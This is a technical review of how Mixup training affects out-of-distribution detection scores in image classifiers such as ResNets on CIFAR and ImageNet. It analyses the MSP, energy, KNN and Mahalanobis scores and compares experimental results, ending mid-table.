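# Mixup and out-of-distribution detection: when training on blended images helps, when it hurts, and for which detection scores

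## How unfamiliar inputs are detected, and what Mixup changes in training

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture shows something that is not on the list. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of catching such pictures before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the classes in the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from classes or sources absent from that data.

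Mixup trains classifiers on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. It usually raises accuracy, but researchers disagree about its effect on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, found that it makes networks less overconfident on unfamiliar images, while Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, found that it makes those images harder to detect. The way a detector works explains why these findings conflict less than they seem to.

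CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. A network trained on it has no correct answer for a house number from SVHN, a collection of digits photographed in the street, but it can still be highly confident. In one example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), the network's confidence was 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 on a house number. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would need a threshold between those two values to separate the images. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits was also confident when given random noise, averaging 91%.

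### Features, logits and thresholds

The last hidden layer of a classifier turns an image x into a vector h(x), its feature vector, typically a few hundred numbers or more. The final layer computes from it one raw number per class, the logit:

fᵢ(x) = wᵢ · h(x) + bᵢ

where the weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ belong to class i. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

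pᵢ(x) = exp fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

A detector computes a single number S(x) from some of these quantities and accepts the input as ID if S(x) reaches a threshold. In the formulas below, a higher S means a more familiar input. These scores are all post-hoc, meaning they are computed on a trained network without retraining it. Other methods change the training. Outlier exposure, for example, adds real outlier images and trains the network to assign them equal probability for every class. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) groups post-hoc scores by the information they use, chiefly the outputs or the features. This division matters for Mixup because a training method can change the outputs and the features in different ways.

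The right threshold depends on how many false alarms a user will tolerate, so researchers mostly report two summary figures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass, so lower is better. However, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, counts OOD inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is instead the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under either convention.

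### Scores computed from the outputs

The oldest of the common scores is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the network's confidence in its top class:

S(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

Predictive entropy uses the whole set of probabilities:

H(x) = −Σᵢ pᵢ(x) log pᵢ(x)

The entropy H(x) is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches log K when all K classes are equally likely, so the familiarity score is −H(x). In practice this score tends to agree with MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a closely related measure, the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, gave detection results highly correlated with those of MSP.

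Confidence has a defect when there are many classes. A perfectly familiar photograph of a dog may split its probability between two similar breeds and so receive a low MSP, though nothing about it is strange. For this reason Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit, taken before softmax makes the classes compete:

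S(x) = maxᵢ fᵢ(x)

The change barely raised average AUROC on CIFAR-10, from 90.08% to 90.22%. It raised AUROC from 85.2% to 87.2% for networks trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and from 76.0% to 85.8% for networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs.

The energy score of Liu and colleagues keeps all the logits:

S(x) = log Σᵢ exp fᵢ(x)

(Strictly, the energy is the negative of this quantity, at a temperature of one.) The energy score lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes, so energy and maximum logit usually order inputs similarly. The logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, so anything that shifts both equally cancels. For example, if one image gives three classes the logits 9, 3 and 0, and another gives them 5, −1 and −4, the softmax probabilities are identical, with a top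 value of 0.997, but the energy scores are about 9 and 5. The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, can carry evidence of familiarity. The house number and the CIFAR-10 picture had energy scores of 7.11 and 11.19, much further apart than their MSPs of 0.99 and 1.0.

However, *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes receive systematically larger logits on ID data regardless of the image, so a raw energy score mixes this class bias with real signs of unfamiliarity. OOD inputs also differ in the shape of their logits. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), they tend to have a lower top logit and higher logits for the remaining classes.

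Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 network and cut the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.0% to 33.0%, but AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On house numbers, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, while AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0%. A study that reports only one of these measures can give a false impression, because FPR95 describes a single threshold and AUROC describes the whole ordering.

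### Scores computed from the features

A second approach ignores the outputs and asks how far the feature vector lies from those of the training images. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first scale every feature vector to length one, z = h/‖h‖, and then measure the distance to the k-th nearest training example:

S(x) = −‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

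The KNN score used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It depends only on the direction of the feature vector, because the scaling removes its length.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, instead treat each class as a cloud of points around its mean μ_c, with one covariance matrix C for all the classes. The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance to the nearest cloud:

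S(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score gives less weight to directions in which training features vary widely. With a CIFAR-10 network and house numbers as the OOD set, the score reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for MSP. Lee and colleagues raised it to 99.1% by adding a small perturbation to the input and combining several layers. The method assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, but Sun and colleagues found that the features of their own network did not. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the Mahalanobis score accepted 9% of house numbers as in-distribution at the FPR95 threshold, but 84% of scenes from Places365. Its average FPR95 over five OOD sets was 37.9%, about the same as for energy (38.0%) and higher than for KNN (29.2%).

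### Near and far test sets

Such swings make the choice of OOD images important. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, distinguishes near-OOD sets, which differ from the training data only in what they depict, from far-OOD sets, which also differ in style or domain. For a CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of 200 kinds of object) are near, while handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes are far. ImageNet's classes are too varied to divide its OOD sets by meaning, so in version 1.5 Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how hard they were to detect, which means that "near" on ImageNet is more or less defined as "difficult".

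The AUROC figures below come from the version 1.5 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues and are for networks trained without Mixup. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50, two sizes of a standard architecture.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
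| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |

No score is best on every benchmark. KNN is the best of the five on CIFAR-10, but on near-OOD images for ImageNet it is well behind the three output scores, and Mahalanobis distance does little better than chance. A claim that a training method "improves OOD detection" is therefore incomplete without the score and the test set.

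### What Mixup does to images and labels

Plain training shows the network one unmixed image at a time with a one-hot label, a list of zeros with a single 1 for the true class. Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced, takes two random training images and forms

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

with a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1. Let x₁ be a bird, x₂ a truck and λ = 0.7. Where a pixel has brightness 200 in the bird picture and 100 in the truck picture, the blend has 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The result looks like a bird with a faint truck showing through, and its label is 0.7 bird, 0.3 truck and zero for everything else.

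With this blend's label, the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to bird and 0.3 to truck, which puts the bird logit about 0.85 above the truck logit. With a one-hot label, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap between the true class's logit and the others grows.

For each blend, or each batch of blends, the training program draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. The mean is always one half, and the standard deviation is 1/(2√(2α + 1)), so a larger α gives a narrower spread. At α = 0.2 the standard deviation is 0.42, and most draws fall close to 0 or 1, so one image dominates the blend. At α = 1 every value of λ is equally likely. At α = 10 the standard deviation is only 0.11, and most blends are nearly even. As α approaches zero, Mixup approaches plain training. At any α above zero, λ is almost never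 exactly 0 or 1. Pinto and colleagues note that the network therefore practically never trains on a clean image, though at a small α many blends come close to one.

Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on the CIFAR sets, where Mixup lowered a ResNet-18's error rate from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, α values between 0.1 and 0.4 beat training without Mixup, while large values caused underfitting. Blending only images of the same class did not produce these gains.

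Two related procedures recur in the evidence. CutMix pastes a rectangular patch of one image into another and blends the labels by area: a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in an image of 32 by 32 covers a quarter of it, so the labels mix 0.75 to 0.25. Label smoothing leaves the image alone and moves a small share ε of the label evenly onto all K classes. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. (Thulasidasan and colleagues describe a variant that spreads the share over the other classes only, which gives 0.90 and about 0.011.)

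### Why lower confidence need not mean better detection

Being less confident on unfamiliar images does not necessarily make a network better at rejecting them. A threshold separates inputs by the order of their scores, which depends on the familiar images as much as on the unfamiliar ones. In the following invented example, each network receives the same three ID images and three OOD images, scored by MSP.

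| | MSP on ID images | MSP on OOD images | ID–OOD pairs in the right order | OOD images accepted if all ID images pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.96, 0.90, 0.85 | 8 of 9 (AUROC 89%) | 1 of 3 |
| Mixup | 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.72, 0.60, 0.50 | 6 of 9 (AUROC 67%) | 2 of 3 |

Detection gets worse even though average confidence on the OOD images drops from 0.90 to 0.61, because confidence on the ID images also drops and the two groups now overlap more. The difference between the group averages is not a reliable measure of detection either. Here it widens slightly, from 0.067 to 0.077, while AUROC falls by 22 points. If a training method halved every score, it would halve that difference but leave AUROC and FPR95 unchanged, because the scores would stay in the same order.

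The same thing happens with real networks. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, trained without Mixup, on photographs of scenes from the SUN collection. The CIFAR-100 network was less confident on these photographs, averaging 56% against the CIFAR-10 network's 72%, yet its AUROC was lower, at 91% against 95%. It was presumably less confident on familiar images as well, because it had a hundred classes to choose from.

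Calibration and error detection are easy to confuse with OOD detection. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Error detection means identifying familiar images that the network gets wrong, such as a blurred bird labelled as a frog. Krumpl and colleagues measure it separately, by how well a score ranks correctly classified ID images above misclassified ones.

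## Why Mixup can narrow the gap: the mathematical analysis

Mixup harms detection when it makes the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Pinto and colleagues attributed this to the labels the network trains on. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, attributed it to the gradient of the training loss. Both explanations have gaps, and one can also reasonably argue that Mixup should improve detection.

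### High entropy on every input

Pinto and colleagues begin by noting that Mixup trains on almost no clean images. Each label splits the probability between two classes, unless the two blended images share a class. A large network can fit whatever labels it is trained on. Just as one-hot labels make it overconfident, they argue, split labels make it split its probability on every input. Entropy is then high on both familiar and unfamiliar images, so a threshold on entropy separates them poorly.

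To illustrate this, they trained a WideResNet, a wider version of ResNet, on CIFAR-10. They took 1,000 pairs of images from different classes, made 20 blends of each pair with λ evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and recorded the entropy of the predictions. After plain training, the entropy was low at every λ. Mixup raised it at almost every λ, so the network was also less confident on familiar images.

The premise is weaker than it sounds, because the α values that gave the best accuracy were small: 0.3 on the CIFAR sets and 0.1 on ImageNet. One image has a weight of at least 0.99 in about 28% of blends at α = 0.3 and about 64% at α = 0.1. These blends look like clean photographs, and their labels are nearly one-hot. A network can also detect how strongly an image is mixed, because the second image shows through the first. It could in principle divide its probability between the two classes on visible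 blends and remain certain on clean images.

*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) derives a formula for the classifier that minimises the Mixup loss, assuming a sufficiently flexible family of classifiers. Under mild conditions on the data, this classifier also minimises the ordinary training loss, so it assigns probability 1 to the true class of every clean training image. (The paper also constructs a dataset on which this fails.) High entropy on clean images therefore does not follow from the Mixup objective alone. When it does occur, the cause is probably that a real network, after finite training, does not reach this minimiser.

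Temperature scaling shows how far confidence drops in practice. It divides all the logits by a number T, chosen after training to bring confidence into line with accuracy. A T above 1 means that the network was overconfident, and a T below 1 that it was underconfident. Pinto and colleagues fitted these values:

| Training set and network | T after plain training | T after Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 1.32 | 0.73 |
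| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.51 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.19 | 1.06 |

Mixup lowered T every time, but it made the networks underconfident only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 they remained slightly overconfident, yet their AUROC still fell on most OOD sets, so underconfidence cannot fully explain the drop.

The argument has another gap, because a network with high entropy on every input could still rank the inputs well if its entropy were even higher on unfamiliar ones. The entropy experiment used only CIFAR-10 images and their blends, so it doesn't show whether entropy rose more on ID or OOD images.

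### The push on the top logit

Xiong and colleagues analysed the maximum logit score. Their Proposition 4.1 is that one step of gradient descent raises the top logit less under Mixup or label smoothing than under plain training. It starts from the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class j:

∂L/∂fⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

This gradient is the predicted probability minus the target, and gradient descent moves the logit in the opposite direction. Suppose the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.9. With a target of 1, the difference is −0.1, which pushes the bird logit up. With a target of 0.7, it is +0.2, which pushes the logit down twice as hard. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 and ten classes sets the target at 0.91, so the logit is still pushed up, but only a tenth as hard as in plain training. The gradients under label smoothing and plain training always differ by ε(1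 − 1/K), here 0.09, whatever the network predicts, and the label-smoothing half of the proposition follows almost directly from this.

The word "almost" is needed because training changes the logits only indirectly, by adjusting weights. All classes share the layers that compute the features, so the other classes' gradients also affect the top logit. The supplement to *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* drops these cross-effects on the grounds that the top logit's gradient is much larger than the rest. With a Mixup label this can be false. Suppose the label is 0.7 "bird" and 0.3 "truck", and the network gives "bird" 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over nine other classes, including "truck". The gradient is then 0.2 for "bird" but about −0.29 for "truck". Dropping the cross-effects is harmless in the last layer, where each class has its own weights, but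 in earlier layers they could strengthen or weaken the effect.

Mixup raises another difficulty. The bird example changes the label and keeps the image, whereas Mixup changes both. If the network already gives the blended picture a probability of 0.7 for "bird", its label exerts no push at all. To compare the two kinds of training on the same clean image, Xiong and colleagues borrowed an approximation from Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *MixupE*:

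L_mixup ≈ L + Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ) fₖ

Zou and colleagues showed that Mixup adds terms involving derivatives of every order to the ordinary loss. The expression above keeps only the first term, and assumes that the training images average to zero and that the network acts on each image like a linear function with no offset. The original expression multiplies the first term by the average of 1 − λ, where λ is the mixing weight of the image around which the loss is expanded. This average equals α/(2α + 1), or one seventh at α = 0.2. The version above omits it, which changes the size of the effect but not its sign.

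The sign is where the proof fails. Differentiating the approximation gives the Mixup gradient minus the plain one. For the top logit, when the top class is the true one, this difference is

Σₖ pₖ [1 + p₁ log(pₖ / p₁)]

where p₁ is the top probability and the sum runs over the other classes. Proposition 4.1 requires it to be zero or more. With p₁ = 0.9 and the rest spread evenly over nine classes, it comes to 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 4.39), or about −0.30. Taken literally, the approximation implies that Mixup pushes a confident top logit up harder than plain training does. With ten classes and an even remainder, the inequality holds only while the top probability is below about 0.48. Xiong and colleagues remark that for correctly classified images the terms are close to zero. They do approach zero as confidence approaches 1, but from the negative side.

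The problem probably lies more in the approximation than in the conclusion. With a blend's divided label, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the logits, whereas with a one-hot label it keeps falling as the gap grows. Long training with Mixup must therefore limit the gap for blends, and probably also for clean images that resemble lightly mixed ones. An experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues also suggests that the divided labels are needed to temper confidence. When they blended images but gave each blend the one-hot label of its heavier component, the improvement in calibration disappeared.

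Zou and colleagues had found a related problem with the first-order term. Early in training on CIFAR-10, some of its coefficients were negative, so Mixup could enlarge the derivatives it was supposed to restrain. Their method, MixupE, adds the absolute value of the term to the loss to prevent this.

Even a sound proof of Proposition 4.1 would cover only one training step from one set of weights. After thousands of steps, a network trained with Mixup and one trained without it have different features and probabilities, so a comparison at equal p no longer applies. The proposition also concerns only training images. OOD images contribute no gradient, and their logits change only because training updates the weights they pass through.

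### Unequal shrinkage

A lower top logit does not by itself hurt detection, because a uniform drop leaves the scores in the same order. Proposition 4.2 of Xiong and colleagues gives a condition under which the drop can hurt detection. Let r_ID and r_OOD be the fractions by which the top logit shrinks on ID and OOD images. If the ID scores are non-negative and r_OOD < r_ID < 1, AUROC cannot rise, and any decrease in AUROC grows with (r_ID − r_OOD)/(1 − r_OOD).

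The reason takes only a few lines. Before the shrinkage, an ID–OOD pair is in the right order if

s_OOD ≤ s_ID

Afterwards it is in the right order if (1 − r_OOD) s_OOD ≤ (1 − r_ID) s_ID, which is the same as

s_OOD ≤ c · s_ID, with c = (1 − r_ID)/(1 − r_OOD)

Since c is below 1, this is a stricter condition. Some pairs may fall out of order, and no pair can come into it.

In a made-up example, a detector's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 10 on ID images, a mean of 6 on OOD images and a standard deviation of 2 on both.

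| Case | ID mean and spread | OOD mean and spread | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before shrinkage | 10, 2 | 6, 2 | 92% | 36% |
| Both shrink by 40% | 6, 1.2 | 3.6, 1.2 | 92% | 36% |
| ID shrinks by 40%, OOD by 20% | 6, 1.2 | 4.8, 1.6 | 73% | 69% |
| The same means, but narrower spreads | 6, 0.5 | 4.8, 0.5 | 96% | 23% |

Shrinking both groups' scores by 40% changes nothing. When the OOD scores shrink by only half as much as the ID scores, AUROC falls by about 20 points and the detector accepts nearly twice as many OOD images. In the last row, the average score falls by 40% on ID images and by 20% on OOD images, as in the row above, yet detection improves because the scores within each group have moved closer together. Proposition 4.2 excludes this case by assuming that all scores in a group shrink by the same fraction. Xiong and colleagues extend the proposition to varying fractions,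 but only where every ID score shrinks more than every OOD score, and real ID and OOD datasets are unlikely to meet that condition.

The proposition therefore leaves open whether the top logit shrinks more on ID or OOD images. Xiong and colleagues measured this with ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Label smoothing and Mixup both lowered the top logit, by a larger proportion on ID images than on OOD images. Two augmentations that don't change the labels, random erasing (which blanks out part of an image) and TrivialAugment (which applies one randomly chosen distortion), had little effect on it. The team also confirmed that the top logits of ID images in this dataset were never negative, as the proposition requires.

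The measurement supports the explanation, but CutMix may account for much of the shrinkage. According to the supplement, the networks labelled "mixup" were trained with both Mixup, at α = 0.2, and CutMix, at α = 1. Mixup alone lowered AUROC much less than the combination did.

Nothing in the two propositions implies that ID images should shrink more. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, come closest to deriving such an inequality, though for label smoothing and for errors on familiar classes. Let q be the true probability that the predicted class is correct. Compared with plain training, label smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit of

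ε(q − 1/K)

With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the push is 0.085 when q is 0.95 and 0.04 when q is 0.5, so label smoothing restrains predictions that deserve confidence more than those that do not.

They also tested label smoothing on a pool of 40,000 ImageNet photographs and 50,889 sketches of the same classes, and kept the most confident tenth of the predictions, about 9,100. Of these, 1,148 were for sketches after plain training, 1,666 with ε = 0.1, and 2,280 with ε = 0.2. The error rate on the accepted sketches rose from 6.4% to 17.8% and then 24.1%. The less familiar sketches had moved up the confidence ranking relative to the photographs, which is the pattern that Xiong and colleagues found in the logits.

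The formula describes the gradient on a training example, and OOD images are not training examples. We therefore can't set q to zero for an OOD image, on the grounds that it has no correct class, and conclude that its top logit is not pushed down at all. Xia and colleagues deliberately trained without Mixup and left its effect on error detection to future work. Xiong and colleagues say that poor error detection does not imply poor OOD detection, and they point to earlier work in which the two moved in opposite directions.

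The analysis concerns logits, so it gives no reason to expect the same damage to scores computed from features. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), Mixup lowered the energy score's AUROC by about 15 points and raised KNN's by about 2.5.

### The case for a wider gap

The opposing argument is that Mixup should widen the gap between ID and unfamiliar images. Plain training doesn't constrain the network's output between the classes, so the network may be highly confident there. Mixup fills this region with blended images whose labels are divided between classes. If an unfamiliar image falls in the same region, the network should divide its probability on that image too, while staying fairly confident on clean ID images. Thulasidasan and colleagues interpreted their results this way, arguing that training on interpolated examples with softened labels reduces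 overconfidence away from the training data.

For this to work, the network must stay confident on clean images, and the result on the ideal Mixup classifier shows that this is possible. OOD images must also lie where the blends lie, which is more doubtful. Every blend falls inside the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training images, but a house number from SVHN is not an average of two CIFAR-10 photographs. The network's lower confidence on blends must therefore extend to quite different images, and the Mixup loss does not guarantee that it will.

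Thulasidasan and colleagues raised the point about the convex hull and tested it. They trained networks on STL-10, a ten-class set of colour photographs, then moved images away from the training data in increasingly large random steps. The network trained without Mixup first lost confidence, then regained it as the images turned into noise, so a confidence threshold would have accepted them again. The Mixup network's confidence declined more gradually, roughly in step with its accuracy. At the largest perturbation it still classified about 25% of the images correctly, while the other network had fallen to the 10% expected from guessing. Some of the benefit therefore extends beyond the convex hull, at least towards random noise. The test did not include OOD photographs, which have edges, textures and objects that can resemble those of a known class.

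The labels also limit how uncertain Mixup can train a network to be. Each label covers at most two known classes, and one of the two images always has a weight of at least one half, so the target for its class never drops below 0.5. An even blend of a bird and a truck has a label entropy of log 2, about 0.69, compared with 2.3 for the uniform labels of outlier exposure with ten classes.

Xiong and colleagues scored the blends themselves, using the maximum logit. On their networks, the closer a blend was to half and half, the harder it was to tell from an OOD image, which supports the opposing argument's premise that blends resemble unfamiliar images. But they also concluded that training with Mixup made clean ID images harder to distinguish from blends. Pinto and colleagues' RegMixup addresses this by adding a loss on clean images.

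### Blends that collide with real images

A blend can also be a valid image of another class. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) named this manifold intrusion in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. The data manifold is the set of all valid inputs, each with exactly one correct label, and most arrangements of pixels lie outside it. In the paper's example, an even blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 looks like an 8, but its Mixup label is half "1" and half "5", with no weight on "8".

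Guo and colleagues proved that no classifier can fit both the correct label and the Mixup label when a blend of images from two different classes is itself a valid input. The correct label puts all the probability on one class, while the Mixup label splits it between two, so the network must fit one of them badly or compromise. The result is underfitting. On CIFAR-100 cut to a fifth of its images, they found that Mixup reduced accuracy when α was badly chosen.

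The compromise also affects confidence. Suppose nine tenths of the examples at some point are genuine 8s and one tenth are intruding equal blends of 1 and 5. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "8" and 0.05 each to "1" and "5". The network becomes less sure of the 8 even though the digit itself is unambiguous. Since collisions by definition happen at valid inputs, intrusion is one reason Mixup might lower confidence more on ID images than on OOD images. This is an inference, as Guo and colleagues did not study OOD detection.

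How often collisions occur depends on the data and on α. Digits are simple shapes, so a blend of two can easily look like a third, whereas two colour photographs rarely average into a convincing photograph of something else. Thulasidasan and colleagues linked intrusion to the underconfidence they saw at large α, where blends lie far from both originals. They found the best calibration at α between 0.2 and 0.4. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) points out that labels can also conflict when a blend matches no real image, because two different pairs of images can produce the same blend with different labels.

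## Experiments that train the same network with and without Mixup

The analysis does not show whether Mixup lowers scores more on familiar or unfamiliar images. The direct way to test this is to train the same network design on the same data with and without Mixup, then compare AUROC on the same OOD images. Five research teams have done this with scores computed from the classifier's outputs. The effect of Mixup on AUROC ranged from a gain of 23 points to a loss of 38.

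### A gain on STL-10

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, on the ten classes of STL-10, with and without Mixup (α = 0.4). Using MSP as the detection score, they tested both versions on photographs from ImageNet classes not in the training data and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training images.

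They also tried two alternatives that don't need Mixup, temperature scaling of the plain network and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network at test time and averages several predictions, in this case ten.

| Method | AUROC, unseen ImageNet classes | AUROC, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 80.57% | 73.28% |
| Mixup | 83.28% | 95.93% |
| Plain training with dropout at test time | 78.93% | 70.57% |
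| Plain training with temperature scaling | 56.2% | 54.2% |

Mixup came first on both sets. Its larger gain, almost 23 points, was on noise, which few users will ever feed to a classifier. On real photographs it gained 2.7 points, and the paper does not report the spread over repeated runs. Thulasidasan and colleagues note that the experiment covered only two datasets and one network.

The temperature-scaling row, where AUROC falls from 81% to 56%, is hard to explain. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute the drop to lower confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images alike, but dividing the logits by T affects AUROC only if it changes the order of the images, which can happen with ten classes but not with two. For example, if one image's top logit leads one rival by 4 and the other eight by 20, while another image's top logit leads all nine rivals by 7, their confidences are 0.982 and 0.992.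 At T = 2 they become 0.88 and 0.79, reversing their order. A drop this large would require a great many such reversals, and an error in the evaluation seems at least as likely. The other rows do not depend on the temperature, so the comparison of Mixup with plain training may still be sound, but the unexplained drop is a reason not to rely on this experiment alone.

### Losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

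Pinto and colleagues ran a larger comparison and found the reverse. They trained a WideResNet and a ResNet-50 on each CIFAR dataset, using α = 0.3 for Mixup, and averaged every figure over five training runs. Each cell gives the AUROC after plain training, then after Mixup.

| Training set | OOD set | WideResNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.61% → 83.17% | 88.61% → 84.24% |
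| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 96.00% → 87.53% | 93.20% → 89.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.44% → 84.02% | 87.82% → 84.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.06% → 78.37% | 79.33% → 77.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 79.68% → 78.68% | 82.45% → 76.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 80.99% → 80.61% | 79.89% → 80.14% |

Mixup lowered detection AUROC in eleven of the twelve comparisons but raised classification accuracy by about one point for all four pairings of network and training set.

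AUROC fell most where Mixup had made the network underconfident. On CIFAR-10, it fell by an average of 5.4 points for the WideResNet (fitted temperature 0.73) and 3.7 points for the ResNet-50 (0.82). For the two CIFAR-100 networks, which were slightly overconfident, it fell by 1.4 and 2.6 points. This fits the explanation that Mixup raises entropy on familiar images, but four networks are too few to establish a trend, and the more overconfident of the two CIFAR-100 networks had the larger drop.

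The comparison is not quite like for like, because Pinto and colleagues gave each method the output score that suited it best. For most methods, presumably including plain training, this was the Dempster-Shafer score:

K / (K + Σᵢ exp fᵢ(x))

The Dempster-Shafer score falls as the energy score rises, so it ranks images in the same order and yields the same AUROC. Mixup did worse with the Dempster-Shafer score, so Pinto and colleagues scored the Mixup networks by predictive entropy instead, which favoured Mixup. Mixup's losses would have been larger if all the networks had been scored by Dempster-Shafer. They would probably have been similar or slightly smaller if entropy had been used throughout, since Pinto and colleagues found that the two scores mostly performed alike.

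On ImageNet, Mixup made almost no difference. A ResNet-50 trained with α = 0.1 reached 55.54% on ImageNet-O, a set of OOD images for ImageNet classifiers, compared with 55.97% after plain training. This is weak evidence that Mixup is harmless at scale, because the plain network was already close to chance, so its score had little room to fall, and because at α = 0.1 most blends are almost identical to one of the original photographs.

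### One augmentation at a time

Xiong and colleagues tested which part of a newer training recipe for ImageNet models was harming detection. They started from a plain recipe and added one ingredient at a time, training a ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNet200 each time. The detection score was the maximum logit. Each figure is a mean over three training runs, and the averages give near-OOD and far-OOD sets equal weight.

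| Training on ImageNet200 | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, OpenOOD's networks | 82.90% | 91.11% | 87.01% | 86.37% |
| Plain, retrained by Xiong and colleagues | 82.43% | 90.84% | 86.64% | 86.40% |
| Mixup, α = 0.2 | 82.47% | 90.49% | 86.48% | 87.11% |
| CutMix, α = 1 | 78.65% | 86.25% | 82.45% | 86.30% |
| Mixup and CutMix together | 81.48% | 88.70% | 85.09% | 86.86% |
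| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 80.74% | 87.25% | 84.00% | 86.87% |
| Random erasing | 82.57% | 90.94% | 86.76% | 86.54% |
| TrivialAugment | 82.43% | 91.15% | 86.79% | 87.04% |

Compared with the first row, which Xiong and colleagues used as their baseline, Mixup alone scored 0.5 points lower, label smoothing 3.0 lower and CutMix 4.6 lower. Even the 0.5-point drop may be an overestimate, because the OpenOOD team trained the networks in the first row. Xiong and colleagues also repeated plain training themselves, and Mixup scored less than 0.2 points below that result overall and level with it on near-OOD images.

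Random erasing and TrivialAugment, which Xiong and colleagues regard as having minimal impact, score 0.2 to 0.3 points worse than the first row. The effect of Mixup at α = 0.2 is closer to theirs than to that of label smoothing. On this dataset, the damage that Xiong and colleagues attribute to their combined "mixup" therefore comes mainly from CutMix.

Stronger mixing does more harm. They repeated the experiment with larger values of α:

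| α | Mixup: average AUROC | Mixup: accuracy | CutMix: average AUROC | CutMix: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
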